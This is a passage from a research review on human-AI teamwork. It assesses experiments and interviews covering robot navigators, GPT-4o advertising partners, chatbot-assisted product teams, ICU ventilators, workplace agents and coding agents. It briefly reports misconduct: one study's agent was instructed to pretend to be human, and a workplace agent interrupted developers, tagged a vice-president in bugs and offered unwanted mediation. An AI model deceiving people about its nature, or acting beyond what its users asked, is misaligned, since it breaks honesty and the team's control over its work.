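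With the robot, the commanders showed less of the brain activity that researchers associate with social thinking, but only at one electrode, behind the right ear. Spenceley and Mehta found no other significant change in the commanders' individual activity, and none in the safety officers'. They had predicted that the robot would reduce the commander's mental load, but it did not.

Synchrony between the two participants was slightly higher with the robot at several electrodes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest reported difference was between 0.379 and 0.390, and others were as small as 0.197 against 0.198. Spenceley and Mehta did not correct for multiple comparisons. If they tested all 32 electrodes in each of their five frequency ranges, about eight of the 160 tests would come out significant by chance, and they report six significant results. The results at one electrode on the left side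 of the head passed the usual significance threshold by a wide margin and deserve another test, but the rest are no more than could be expected from noise.

Even if the increase is real, its meaning is unclear. Earlier studies mostly treated synchrony as a sign of good cooperation. In this study, teams with higher synchrony found fewer victims, so Spenceley and Mehta interpret the extra synchrony as a possible "hidden cost" of working with the robot. They had predicted only that synchrony would differ between the two kinds of team, so a change in either direction would have supported their prediction. The link with performance is also modest, as they estimate that an increase of 0.01 in overall synchrony was associated with finding about a quarter of a victim fewer.

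A more tangible difference was in "stopped communication", which averaged 6.2 seconds with the robot and 1.0 with the human. The methods section describes this as the time during which the team stopped communicating, but the caption to the results describes it as time spent standing still to discuss what to do next. In the 2001 framework, a team that stops to discuss its route is planning, while a team that falls silent may be failing to coordinate, so the finding could mean that the robot led people to do more teamwork or less.

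#### Are these teams a distinct kind?

Spenceley and Mehta conclude that teams of several humans and a robot are "a fundamentally distinct team construct" and not an extension of human teams, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. If the claim were true, findings about one kind of team might transfer poorly to the other.

The two navigators differed in more than whether they were presented as human or robot. The human spoke live, while the robot played recordings. Before the trials, participants had also spent five to ten minutes planning a picnic with the human navigator to get to know one another. A commander might trust the human more because they were already acquainted. Spenceley and Mehta also did not find out whether participants believed that the robot was autonomous. They acknowledge that some may have guessed that a person was controlling it, a possibility Larson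 had checked for Vero.

A difference between two sets of teams also does not make them different kinds of team, since all-human teams differ from one another in trust and in how often they stop to talk, depending on whether members are old friends or new recruits. Better evidence of a difference in kind would be a change in the causal links, for example if backup helped human teams and hurt mixed ones. Spenceley and Mehta did not report such a test. They combined human and mixed teams in a single analysis of synchrony and victims, which assumes that the relationship is the same in both.

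The study suggests that equal performance may not be enough to earn a machine equal trust, at least from the person who has to act on its directions. This fits with Larson's finding that people doubted Vero's knowledge before they had any experience with it.

### Team building with a partner described as a machine

Walliser, de Visser and colleagues (2019) tested whether something that improves human teams also helps when people think their partner is a machine. In the two experiments in *Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human–Machine Teaming With Autonomous Agents*, participants worked with a partner described as either a human or an autonomous agent.

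The first experiment varied whether participants were to think of the partner as a teammate or a tool. Thinking of it as a teammate improved how people felt and behaved towards it, but did not improve performance. This is useful evidence in the dispute over the word "teammate", because it suggests that the label has some effect on people but may not affect performance.

In the second experiment, some participants first did a team-building exercise with their partner, in which they set goals and clarified roles. The exercise improved feelings, behaviour and performance. Goal specification is one of the ten processes, and clarifying roles is much like planning, so the improvement came from doing teamwork before the task and not just from a friendlier description of the partner. The result agrees with the trials of teamwork training in human teams.

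In both experiments, people still communicated more with partners they thought were human. An exercise can therefore help a mixed team without making its members treat the machine like a person. A briefing with the software pilot could be worth the drone crew's time even if the photographer never chats with the pilot.

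## Randomized trials with generative AI in work tasks

Language models can now write, plan and advise without a person secretly helping them, so researchers can give some people an AI partner for an ordinary office task and compare these people with those who have a human partner or none. These trials measure output well, but they are less able to show whether the AI did any teamwork.

### Making advertisements with a human or an AI partner

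Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to a human or an AI partner. Each team had 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a workspace where they could chat, edit the text, pick a stock picture or have an image generator make a new one. The AI partner ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every ten seconds it received the current state of the workspace and chose whether to send a message, make a change or wait. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement.

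Ju and Aral cite the 2001 division into transition, action and interpersonal processes, but they sorted the participants' messages differently. They had a second language model label each message as one of six types. The table shows how the shares of five of these types changed when the partner was an AI, and where each fits in the 2001 framework.

| Message type | Change in share (percentage points) | Place in the 2001 framework |
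|---|---|---|
| Content: information, facts and drafts | +5.0 | Mostly taskwork; coordination if the partner needs the information |
| Process: strategy and logistics | +4.1 | Transition (planning) and action (coordination) |
| Feedback: comments on the work | +2.3 | Action (backup), or transition if the partners are reviewing a finished advertisement |
| Emotional: feelings about the task or session | −4.3 | Interpersonal, if the message helps to manage feelings |
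| Social: rapport and talk unrelated to the task | −6.4 | Interpersonal if it builds cohesion; otherwise not a team process |

The trial's message categories fit the Marks framework only loosely. Because "process" covers both planning and coordination, the trial cannot show which of them increased. Social messages, such as an apology for going to get coffee, fell the most, and Marks and colleagues would not count much of that talk as teamwork.

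People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, but the share of social and emotional messages was 19% lower. These figures imply that people sent the AI about a quarter more social and emotional messages than they would have sent a person, and nearly twice as many messages about the task. This estimate is rough, because people who wrote a lot may have written a different mix. But it suggests that people mostly added instructions and suggestions, and were still sociable.

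The agent's instructions may explain some of the extra talk, because they required it to consult its partner before every action and to prompt a partner who went quiet. They also required it to pretend to be human, although 94.5% of its partners recognised it as an AI.

### Was less interpersonal talk a loss or a saving?

Ju and Aral argue that AI partners need no "social maintenance", since they do not take offence or need encouragement. Their data partly support this. In human pairs, people submitted more advertisements when a larger share of their messages was social or emotional. With an AI partner, a larger share was associated with lower ratings for both text and images. Ju and Aral add that human-AI teams with a larger share of these messages were less productive, but their estimates imply that someone who sent nothing but interpersonal messages would submit only about half an advertisement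 fewer than someone who sent none.

So the shift seems to have helped with the AI, though the same shift between two people might have hurt. However, participants chose how to communicate, and those whose AI partner kept producing bad drafts may have complained more. In that case, the poor work caused the emotional messages. The partners were also strangers who would never work together again, so a 40-minute trial could not detect any later benefits of interpersonal processes.

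In the three minutes after a participant first praised an AI partner's work, the AI's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points, whereas human partners' share did not rise after praise. The praise probably marked the point at which the participant decided to leave more of the writing to the AI.

People may also keep up their social talk when another person is on the team. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent. Each team had 20 minutes for a survival ranking like the one Larson used. Students in the mixed teams used more socially oriented words than those in all-human teams. The agent did much of the guiding and planning, in repetitive messages nearly three times as long as the students'. It also used words like "we" and "us" more than twice as often as its teammates.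 The study counted words from a dictionary, so it cannot show whether a student was being friendly to the other student or to the agent, or whether the agent's "we" reflected anything more than its style.

### Output per person and per team

In the advertising trial, participants with an AI partner submitted an average of 5.8 advertisements, compared with 3.9 per person in the human pairs. Ju and Aral report this as a 50% gain in productivity. But human pairs submitted an average of 7.6 advertisements per team, so replacing one person with the AI reduced the team's output by about a quarter.

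No participants worked alone, so the trial cannot show how many of the 5.8 advertisements depended on having any partner. The rules also slowed the human pairs, because both members had to confirm each submission, whereas a person with an AI partner could submit alone. People with an AI partner made 73% fewer edits to the text, and their advertisements were more often complete. The AI clearly did some of the taskwork, such as writing headlines, but these results don't show whether it contributed to teamwork.

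Independent raters scored text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher than text from human pairs on a seven-point scale, and their images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral suggest that two people could argue about pictures until they found one they both liked, and that GPT-4o was a poor judge of pictures. If they are right about the arguing, the human pairs' advantage on images came partly from teamwork. It may also have come simply from having two people look at each picture.

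Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Ju and Aral calculate that the better text raised the click rate by about 1%, which was too small an effect to give the human-AI teams a detectable advantage overall.

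### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) did include people who worked alone. In a one-day online workshop, employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for products, packaging or marketing that their business units needed. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one research and development specialist and one commercial specialist. The journal version covers 791 participants and reports the following differences from people who worked alone without AI.

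| | Pairs without AI | Individuals with AI | Pairs with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the proposal (standard deviations) | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Change in positive emotions (standard deviations) | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Change in negative emotions (standard deviations) | +0.14 | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| Length of the proposal (words) | +30 | +505 | +544 |

Judges rated the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced. One person with the chatbot did about as well as two people without it, and pairs with the chatbot did not do significantly better than pairs without it.

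Among people who worked alone without the chatbot, researchers tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose market-based ones. With the chatbot, this difference largely disappeared. Among employees who rarely worked on new products, pairs without AI did no better than individuals without it, but individuals with the chatbot did 0.32 standard deviations better.

#### Did the chatbot replace taskwork or teamwork?

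A colleague from another department contributes both taskwork and teamwork, for example by knowing which packaging materials will seal properly and by noticing when the other person is stuck. The narrower gap between specialisms suggests that the chatbot supplied some of the missing knowledge. Many participants also took more than three-quarters of the sentences in their final proposal from the chatbot. Those who worked alone with it had no colleague to coordinate with, so much of the teamwork was unnecessary.

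Dell'Acqua and colleagues roughly estimate how much collaboration the chatbot replaced. The chatbot improved individuals' proposals by 0.37 standard deviations and pairs' proposals by 0.15. From this they infer that about 40% of the individual gain was help that pairs could use too, and that the other 60% replaced something a human teammate would have provided. They call this split indicative only. The gain for pairs was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the true split could be very different. The 60% also includes a colleague's expertise, which is taskwork. Even a chatbot that did no teamwork would help pairs less if it offered ideas that one of them already had.

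Participants had to come up with five ideas and develop one of them. Pairs without AI were better at choosing which one to develop. They chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for participants with AI. Talking ideas over with a colleague may improve people's judgement of them, although pairs with the chatbot could also do this and did not choose as well. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the chatbot may have approved ideas too readily, or that people found it harder to judge ideas they had not worked out themselves. Participants with AI still produced better proposals, because their ideas were better to begin with.

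The results on emotion are also ambiguous. Enthusiasm and frustration are states, and a chatbot can change them without doing anything to manage them. Participants had enrolled partly to learn about generative AI, so those who got to use it may have enjoyed the novelty or been relieved to have help with a hard task. To show that the chatbot motivated people as a teammate would, researchers would have to identify which of its remarks encouraged them and compare its effects with those of an equally capable chatbot that left such remarks out.

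### When each member knows something different

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) used a task that required members to share what they knew. Participants in the advertising and product development trials could do well without anything that only their partner knew. The 215 participants in the 2025 study, all students, formed committees that chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The task was a hidden profile, in which some facts are known to every member and each member also has facts that nobody else has. The shared facts made the best candidate look bad. A committee had to pool the remaining facts to discover that this candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad.

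Some committees consisted of three people. Others had three people and a chatbot, "Alex", which ran on GPT-3.5 and was given all the facts. In a third set of committees, two people worked with a version of Alex that had only the facts a third person would have had. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but did not tell participants how much information it had.

| | Three people | Three people and a fully informed AI | Two people and a partly informed AI |
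|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known to only one member that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Committees that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

The fully informed chatbot more than doubled the share of correct decisions, but it did so by removing the difficulty that the task was meant to create. Committee members no longer had to find out what the others knew, because they could ask the chatbot for the complete list and a recommendation. Most committees accepted the recommendation.

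The partly informed chatbot was more like a teammate, because it took the place of a third member and had facts the other two needed. Committees with this version discussed more facts than all-human committees, but their decisions were no more accurate and were barely better than guessing. Zercher and colleagues think people distrusted facts that no other person could confirm. Some distrust was sensible, since the chatbot recommended the wrong candidate based on incomplete facts. The committees' mistake was failing to combine its facts with their own. In all eight committees that chose correctly, at least one person had preferred the best candidate before the discussion.

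A good human teammate in the chatbot's position might have said that they had only some of the information and asked what the others knew. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied language models in a related role, as facilitators, in a trial with 281 groups of five. The trial used a hidden profile task about where to hold a sporting event. A facilitator's main job is to help the others share what they know, so this role is closer to pure teamwork than Alex's was.

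### Why higher output is not evidence of teamwork

The three main trials differ in how much people needed their AI partner, but each was short and had a goal set by someone outside the team.

| Trial | What people needed from the AI | Length of the work | Who set the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Aral | Nothing essential; a person could make a whole advertisement | 40 minutes | The researchers |
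| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Nothing essential; a person could write the whole proposal | One day | The company |
| Zercher and colleagues | A complete list of facts, or the missing third of the committee's knowledge | Up to 30 minutes | The researchers |

Only the partly informed version of Alex clearly counts as an artificial teammate, but participants saw both versions more as a tool than as a team member. In the advertising trial, the agent could act without waiting for a request, but it had no job of its own. The Procter & Gamble chatbot was even more like equipment.

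A sharper camera would improve the drone crew's photographs even if the crew's teamwork stayed the same. An AI that writes good headlines or knows all the facts about a pilot can likewise raise output without improving teamwork. The reverse happened in the committees, where working with the partly informed chatbot led people to share more but did not improve their decisions. Output and teamwork can therefore change independently, which is another reason to measure both, as Paris and colleagues advise.

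A better test would keep the AI's skill at the task constant and change only what it does for its teammates. In the advertising task, for example, one version of the agent could announce each edit before making it, while another made the same edits silently. If teams with the first version produced better work, the announcements would be the likely reason.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a trial that varied how people used an AI assistant together. All 388 participants, employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., had access to Microsoft Copilot. Some pairs had to follow a set procedure for using it together, and the others worked however they liked. Access to AI therefore could not explain differences between their documents, which makes this design better suited to studying teamwork than one that gives AI to only half the participants. But the session lasted one day,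 and a language model graded the documents and could have given higher scores to pairs that left more of the writing to Copilot.

### Trials that last for weeks

The three main trials used models from 2023 and 2024, and today's agents can do much longer tasks on their own. Longer trials could show whether people and agents develop habits together, as the human drone crews did over five missions.

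*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a 17-day experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, with 647 customer service workers and about 680,000 online chats. In the treatment group, an AI agent handled the chats suited to it, while workers supervised those chats and answered the remaining customers themselves. In a human team, watching a colleague's chats for trouble and stepping in would be team monitoring and backup. The number of chats completed would not measure how well workers did this, because the total could be the same whether the agent rarely needed help or the worker rarely noticed problems. Researchers would need to know when workers stepped in and whether that helped the customer.

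*Out of sync* (2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams that worked with an agent for five weeks, long enough for several performance episodes with a chance to review the work between them. The agent had no episodic memory, so it could not recall particular events from earlier sessions. A human member might remember that last week's plan had left too little time for checking and propose a different one, but this agent would need a reminder, so much of the reviewing would fall to the students. The researchers also changed the agent's configuration during the study and lost one session to a technical error, which makes it harder to separate the effects of time from those of the changes.

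A study at a company can sometimes include more teams and run longer than one in a university course, but without random assignment. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent that worked with more than 20 teams at one technology company for five months and wrote over 11,000 responses. Such a deployment can show what people ask of an agent once it is part of their normal work, but it provides weaker evidence about whether the agent improved their teamwork.

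## Observation and interviews with professional teams

Most participants in the experiments worked with strangers on a task that ended the same day. Members of professional teams have jobs they trained for, some can overrule others, and their mistakes matter after the session is over. A nurse who doubts a senior doctor's diagnosis, for example, risks more by saying so than a student who doubts another student's ranking of survival gear. These differences may change how professionals treat a machine. However, researchers can rarely randomize which professionals work with a machine, or how, so they can seldom tell what caused what.

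### Intensive-care teams and an adaptive ventilator

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness*, observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses during their yearly simulation training at a Swiss teaching hospital. They worked in teams of four, 45 teams in all, and in their real jobs. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a heart attack, severe injuries or septic shock. The AI agent was a ventilator that automatically adjusts breathing support using continuous data from the patient. Every participant had worked with it for at least six months.

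The ventilator has its own role, which doctors and nurses used to perform, and the rest of the treatment depends on it. It therefore fits the definition of an artificial teammate, but barely, because it cannot start a conversation and staff see what it has recorded only when they look at its screen.

Bienefeld and colleagues studied two aspects of teamwork: transactive memory, or knowing who knows what, and speaking up, which means volunteering ideas or concerns to someone who can act on them. Larson measured transactive memory with questionnaires, whereas Bienefeld and colleagues counted how often someone retrieved knowledge from a colleague or the machine. For speaking up, they counted only doubts and contradictions.

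An observer who did not know the hypotheses watched the recordings and coded 9,850 acts and remarks. Asking whether the patient already had a slow heartbeat on arrival counted as accessing a colleague's knowledge. Opening tabs on the ventilator's screen and looking for patterns counted as accessing the AI's knowledge. Proposing a diagnosis counted as developing a hypothesis, and rejecting a teammate's diagnosis because of the ventilator's readings counted as speaking up. A second observer coded a tenth of the data and mostly agreed with the first. Two doctors scored each team's treatment with a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median score.

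Better and worse teams did not differ significantly in how often they did any of these things, so the researchers looked at what people did after each one. The table shows whether one act directly followed another more or less often than expected by chance. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
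| Accessing the AI's knowledge, then a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Accessing the AI's knowledge, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague, then a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that theories of human teams do not automatically generalise to human-AI teams. They also suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when the evidence comes from a machine, because they are less afraid of personal blame. This is plausible in a hospital, where rank discourages people from speaking up, but there is a simpler explanation. Someone who has been silently studying a screen is likely to announce what they found, while someone who asks a colleague a question has to wait for the answer and may then ask another, so they are unlikely to offer a hypothesis next.

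Ordinary monitors would be a useful comparison with the AI system. The observers coded glances at them separately, but Bienefeld and colleagues do not report what people did after those glances. If reading a heart monitor also led to new hypotheses, the effect would have little to do with AI. In the 2001 framework, reading either the AI system's screen or a monitor on the team's behalf is systems monitoring.

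The link with performance is also ambiguous, since more expert teams may be better at both interpreting the ventilator and treating the patient. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that establishing cause would take a randomised trial. Such a trial could put the same crucial fact on the ventilator's screen for some teams and in a nurse's briefing for others, then compare how often each group challenged a wrong diagnosis.

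### Groups that used a chatbot as individuals would

*It's Hard to Use AI as a Team* (Rosani, Farri and colleagues, 2026), a field study of managers, describes teams that had not settled what ChatGPT was for, unlike the hospital staff, who knew their machine's job before they started. The 60 managers came from 12 companies, and all had used generative AI individually. In teams of three or four, they used ChatGPT to help design a response to a strategic problem over five meetings totalling 30 hours. The researchers watched the meetings, read the chat transcripts and surveyed participants after each session.

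During the first session, the managers grew quieter and began to watch the screen. The transcripts looked as if one person had been typing alone. The teams had not introduced themselves to ChatGPT or explained what each member knew. Most gave it a single role, such as researcher, and did not change it. Their messages were often as short as "OK, go ahead", and when ChatGPT proposed a next step, the teams tended to accept it before agreeing among themselves.

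In Marks and colleagues' framework, these teams started the action phase after skipping much of the transition phase. Mission analysis includes identifying the team's resources, such as its members' expertise. A human consultant who joined the meeting would have heard who everyone was and what they wanted.

Before the second session, the researchers gave each team a checklist for reviewing its own transcript, which asked whether members had introduced themselves, given the AI more than one role and explained their reasoning. The teams also received practical tips and ready-made prompts. Most then introduced themselves, and ChatGPT's answers began to reflect their different expertise. They asked it to challenge their assumptions as well as to supply information. Later, they started to discuss each prompt before sending it and to judge the answer before going on. Average engagement rose by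 30%, and two-thirds of participants said that their discussions, alignment and collaboration had improved.

Every team received the checklist, so there was no control group. The managers were also getting used to one another and to the project, which might have raised engagement anyway. Rosani and Farri work for the consultancy Capgemini, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject. The remedy also combined telling ChatGPT who is in the room, which gives it better information, with discussing a prompt beforehand, which is teamwork between people and might also help a group using a search engine. Walliser and colleagues' experiment, in which setting goals and clarifying roles beforehand improved performance, is stronger evidence that the missing phase matters.

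*The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* describes a similar tendency for people in human-AI teams to fall back on minimal exchanges about the task. It recommends training clinicians to ask the AI for information that only it has, because otherwise the information may never come up.

Some teams write down their shared context. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) follows a small scientific team as it moved from ad hoc use of AI to a workflow with shared background files, written specifications and prompts that members wrote together. The researchers interviewed four members and observed five working sessions between March and June 2026. Because the study covers only one team, which chose to change, it illustrates how a group can supply the missing preparation but provides little evidence about the benefits.

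### An agent in the team chat

The agent in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* could act without being asked. It scheduled meetings, filed bug reports, summarised discussions and sent people private advice about their tone. In June and July 2026, researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams that had it. The interviewees had used it for one week to five months. The researchers asked what the agent did for the team, when it had helped or caused trouble, and which roles it should never have. They chose people with good and bad opinions of it, so the interviews show the range of reactions but not how common each was.

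Many of the complaints were about teamwork that looked right but did not fit the situation. The agent treated old drafts as current and left comments about contradictions between them, which interrupted developers' work the next morning. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When two colleagues were having a lively discussion, it offered to arrange a meeting to settle their differences, which neither wanted and they had to decline. It did better when it could judge the situation from the number of messages. In a channel of 1,500 people, for example, it persuaded two who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread.

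One participant described a "bystander effect". When someone asked for help in the chat and the agent responded, colleagues assumed it was handling the problem and stayed silent, although the agent was not helping. Srinivasan and colleagues found that software agents neglected checks that nobody in particular was responsible for. In this participant's account, an agent's visible activity made people less likely to give backup.

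The interviews also raised questions about rank, which laboratory teams of equals seldom face. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Another thought only managers should give feedback on behaviour. But one manager could imagine welcoming a correction from the agent if no colleague dared to make it. Several people wanted the agent to earn its independence, and one team started it on low-stakes tasks, as they would a new employee.

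Some participants moved sensitive conversations to private chats without the agent, and one suspected that their team was using the main chat less. The researchers did not measure this, but message logs could show whether use fell. If the company had randomly chosen when each team received the agent, the logs could also help show whether the agent was the cause.

### Developers who work with coding agents

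Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, began with the writings of four prominent developers who had adopted coding agents early. In 2025, these developers handed over much of the taskwork by letting agents write and test code, but they kept most of the teamwork by dividing the work into pieces and coordinating several agents at once themselves.

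In August and September 2026, Ververs and colleagues asked 242 developers to rate who should do each of 19 tasks, on a scale from the human alone to the agent alone. They classed 171 as users, who worked with coding agents at least monthly and reported using at least one agentic coding tool, and 69 as non-users. Users now thought humans and agents should share two tasks that the early adopters had kept for themselves. One depends on managing the information an agent works from, and the other on planning. Non-users preferred a larger human role in nearly every task.

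This comparison partly separates opinions about a familiar teammate from opinions about an imagined one. It does not show that experience changes people's minds, because developers who trust agents less may avoid using them. The two groups hardly differed on accountability, and both overwhelmingly thought that developers should answer for an agent's mistakes. The sample came from the researchers' own networks and LinkedIn, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the exact proportions are a poor guide to developers in general.

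Developers may not do what they think they should. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 current users about their habits. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Running a command, for example, can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. A developer who reviews the code thoroughly can therefore still be lax about team monitoring.

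Most respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. Wu and colleagues also asked respondents what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, respondents asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Visible actions are close to the observability that Christoffersen and Woods recommended in 2002.

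Both surveys are about individuals and their agents, so they reveal little about how colleagues who each have an agent work together. *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (2026), based on interviews with 13 software professionals in four companies, reports that teams were experimenting with writing prompts together and using AI in group discussions. It also reports that peers interacted less and shared less knowledge informally. A developer who asks an agent how a piece of code works may get a quicker answer but misses the chance to learn which colleague knows that code. Over time, this could weaken the team's transactive memory.

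### What office workers want from an AI

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and drew up a list of 75 qualities. They then surveyed 732 other employees on how important these qualities were in a human co-worker, and another 802 on how important they were in an AI. Each respondent rated about half the list on a scale from "detrimental" to "essential".

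Employees wanted several kinds of coordination more from an AI than from a person, including tracking the shared work, confirming that it has understood, and giving people information when they need it. They also wanted it to direct them to the right expert. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* suggests that AI could strengthen transactive memory by mapping who knows what.

Choudhuri and colleagues called a quality contested if clearly more than 10% of respondents rated it unimportant or detrimental. For AI, the contested qualities included conflict management, building motivation and confidence, and managing emotions, which are the three interpersonal processes of the 2001 framework. One respondent wrote that "AI as a mediator between two parties sounds like a bad idea". Taking initiative and taking ownership of the result were also contested.

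Despite the disagreement, even the least popular of the 75 qualities was very important or essential to 38% of those who rated it for an AI. Respondents were thinking of tools they had used, but they were asked what would make an AI great to work with, so their answers partly describe an imagined teammate. The person who objected to an AI mediator did not say that one had ever mediated for them, whereas a respondent who complained about initiative described an AI that had acted too soon and left them to repair the damage. Reports of actual experience are better evidence about current software, while the ratings are better evidence about what employees would accept.

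### Training with an artificial teammate

Competitive video gamers have long practised with and against software, so some researchers ask them how people should train with AI. *Preparing for Tomorrow's Teamwork* reports interviews with 22 such players about the gaps in their current training and what they would like in future. Their training with AI was mostly in taskwork. A player can use software to practise aiming, for instance, without learning when a teammate will need help. The players' views varied with their expertise, and the desire for an AI that adapts was in tension with the desire for one that is predictable. The researchers recommend that future training also develop social and emotional bonds with the AI and awareness of roles.

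Some of the Microsoft employees would probably object to those bonds. The two groups answered different questions about different work, and a player who spends hundreds of hours with the same software may want different things from it than an employee who asks it to summarise a document. In *Human-autonomy-teaming in e-sports*, professional players and coaches of the football game EA FC also talked about training and forming a team identity, which the researchers consider underexplored in human-machine teams. The players in both studies could describe their existing training from experience, but their recommendations for better training are still predictions. Coaches could test them by having some teams practise roles and coordination while others spend the same number of hours on individual skills.

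## What reviews of human-machine team studies can and cannot pool

Many experiments on human-machine teams are too small to settle much on their own. For example, only ten drone crews flew with the software pilot. Pooling studies can help, as it did for human teams, but an average means little unless the studies measured roughly the same thing. Reviewers of human-machine teams have grouped studies of drone crews, video game partners and people who accept or reject a computer's advice.

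### The picture before language models

By the spring of 2020, researchers had published at least 76 articles on experiments with human-autonomy teams. This count includes only studies in which a person and a software agent depended on each other to reach a common goal, and in which the agent could at least propose actions unprompted and carry them out once a person approved. It leaves out physical robots, because people may react differently to a machine with a body. It includes separate articles about the same experiment if they analysed different measures, so the 76 articles probably cover fewer than 76 experiments.

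All 76 articles reported simulations. Of these, 57 used military or emergency tasks, and 18 used the Arizona drone task. In 45 articles, the team was one person and one agent.

In direct comparisons, all-human teams almost always did better than mixed ones. However, much of this evidence came from the drone project, where crews with the software did much worse than crews with an expert pilot but had mission scores close to those of crews with a novice. In one exception, mixed teams did better, probably because the agents helped manage the workload.

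Researchers mostly measured performance, workload, and three emergent states in the 2001 framework (trust, situational awareness and shared mental models). Communication was the only process they had studied often enough to show a pattern. They rarely examined how planning, coordination or managing emotions affected results.

Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded in *AI-teaming* that adding an AI teammate "often reduces coordination, communication, and trust", but they based this on few studies. They found two on team composition. In one, mixed teams did worst at a simulated emergency response task and all-AI teams did best. In the other, participants told interviewers that an AI teammate made it harder to develop a shared understanding, although a person was secretly playing the AI. They describe four studies on team processes, three of which used a drone task. One of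 those three was apparently Johnson and colleagues' training experiment, which had no all-human crews for comparison.

None of the machines in these studies was a modern language model, so the drone software's poor communication is weak evidence about today's software. Two of the results depend less on the machine's abilities. The participants who complained about the supposed AI were dealing with a person, so a machine's poor language skills cannot explain their complaints. In the fourth process study, replacing a human with an AI in a video game led the remaining people to put in less effort, and coordination failures increased. A more capable machine might give people more reason to leave the work to it. But people's expectations of AI have probably changed since these experiments, so both studies need repeating.

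### Better than a person, but not than the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used two yardsticks. *Augmentation* is how much better a person does with the AI than alone. *Synergy* is how much better the combination does than whichever partner is better alone. If *T* is their performance together, *H* the person's alone, *A* the AI's alone and *s* the standard deviation, then roughly

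augmentation = (*T* − *H*) / *s*

synergy = (*T* − max(*H*, *A*)) / *s*

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from the same study. The AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

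Across all the experiments, average augmentation was 0.64 standard deviations and average synergy was −0.23. Synergy was positive (0.46) when the person was better alone and negative (−0.54) when the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

Schmutz and colleagues mostly compared mixed teams with all-human teams, whereas this meta-analysis compared combinations with a person or an AI working alone, so its negative average can't simply be added to their review as evidence that human-machine teams work badly. About 85% of the meta-analysis's results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person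 and the AI in advance.

Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that one or both partners cannot do alone, because they needed to know how each performed without the other. This excluded much of the most interdependent work. The drone photographer, for example, cannot take a picture unless someone flies the aircraft.

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, average augmentation was 0.53 and average synergy was −0.35. The margins of error on the 2024 and 2026 synergy figures overlap, so the gap may not have grown, but the newer systems had not closed it. Better AI does not automatically improve synergy, because it also raises the standard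 that the combination has to beat.

In the update, combinations did better on both yardsticks when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, a result with more bearing on teams. In 2024, there were too few such experiments to tell. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, since studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. Dividing the work is also only part of organising it, because someone still has to make the parts agree, for example when an AI and a person each write half of a report.

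### Five types of team

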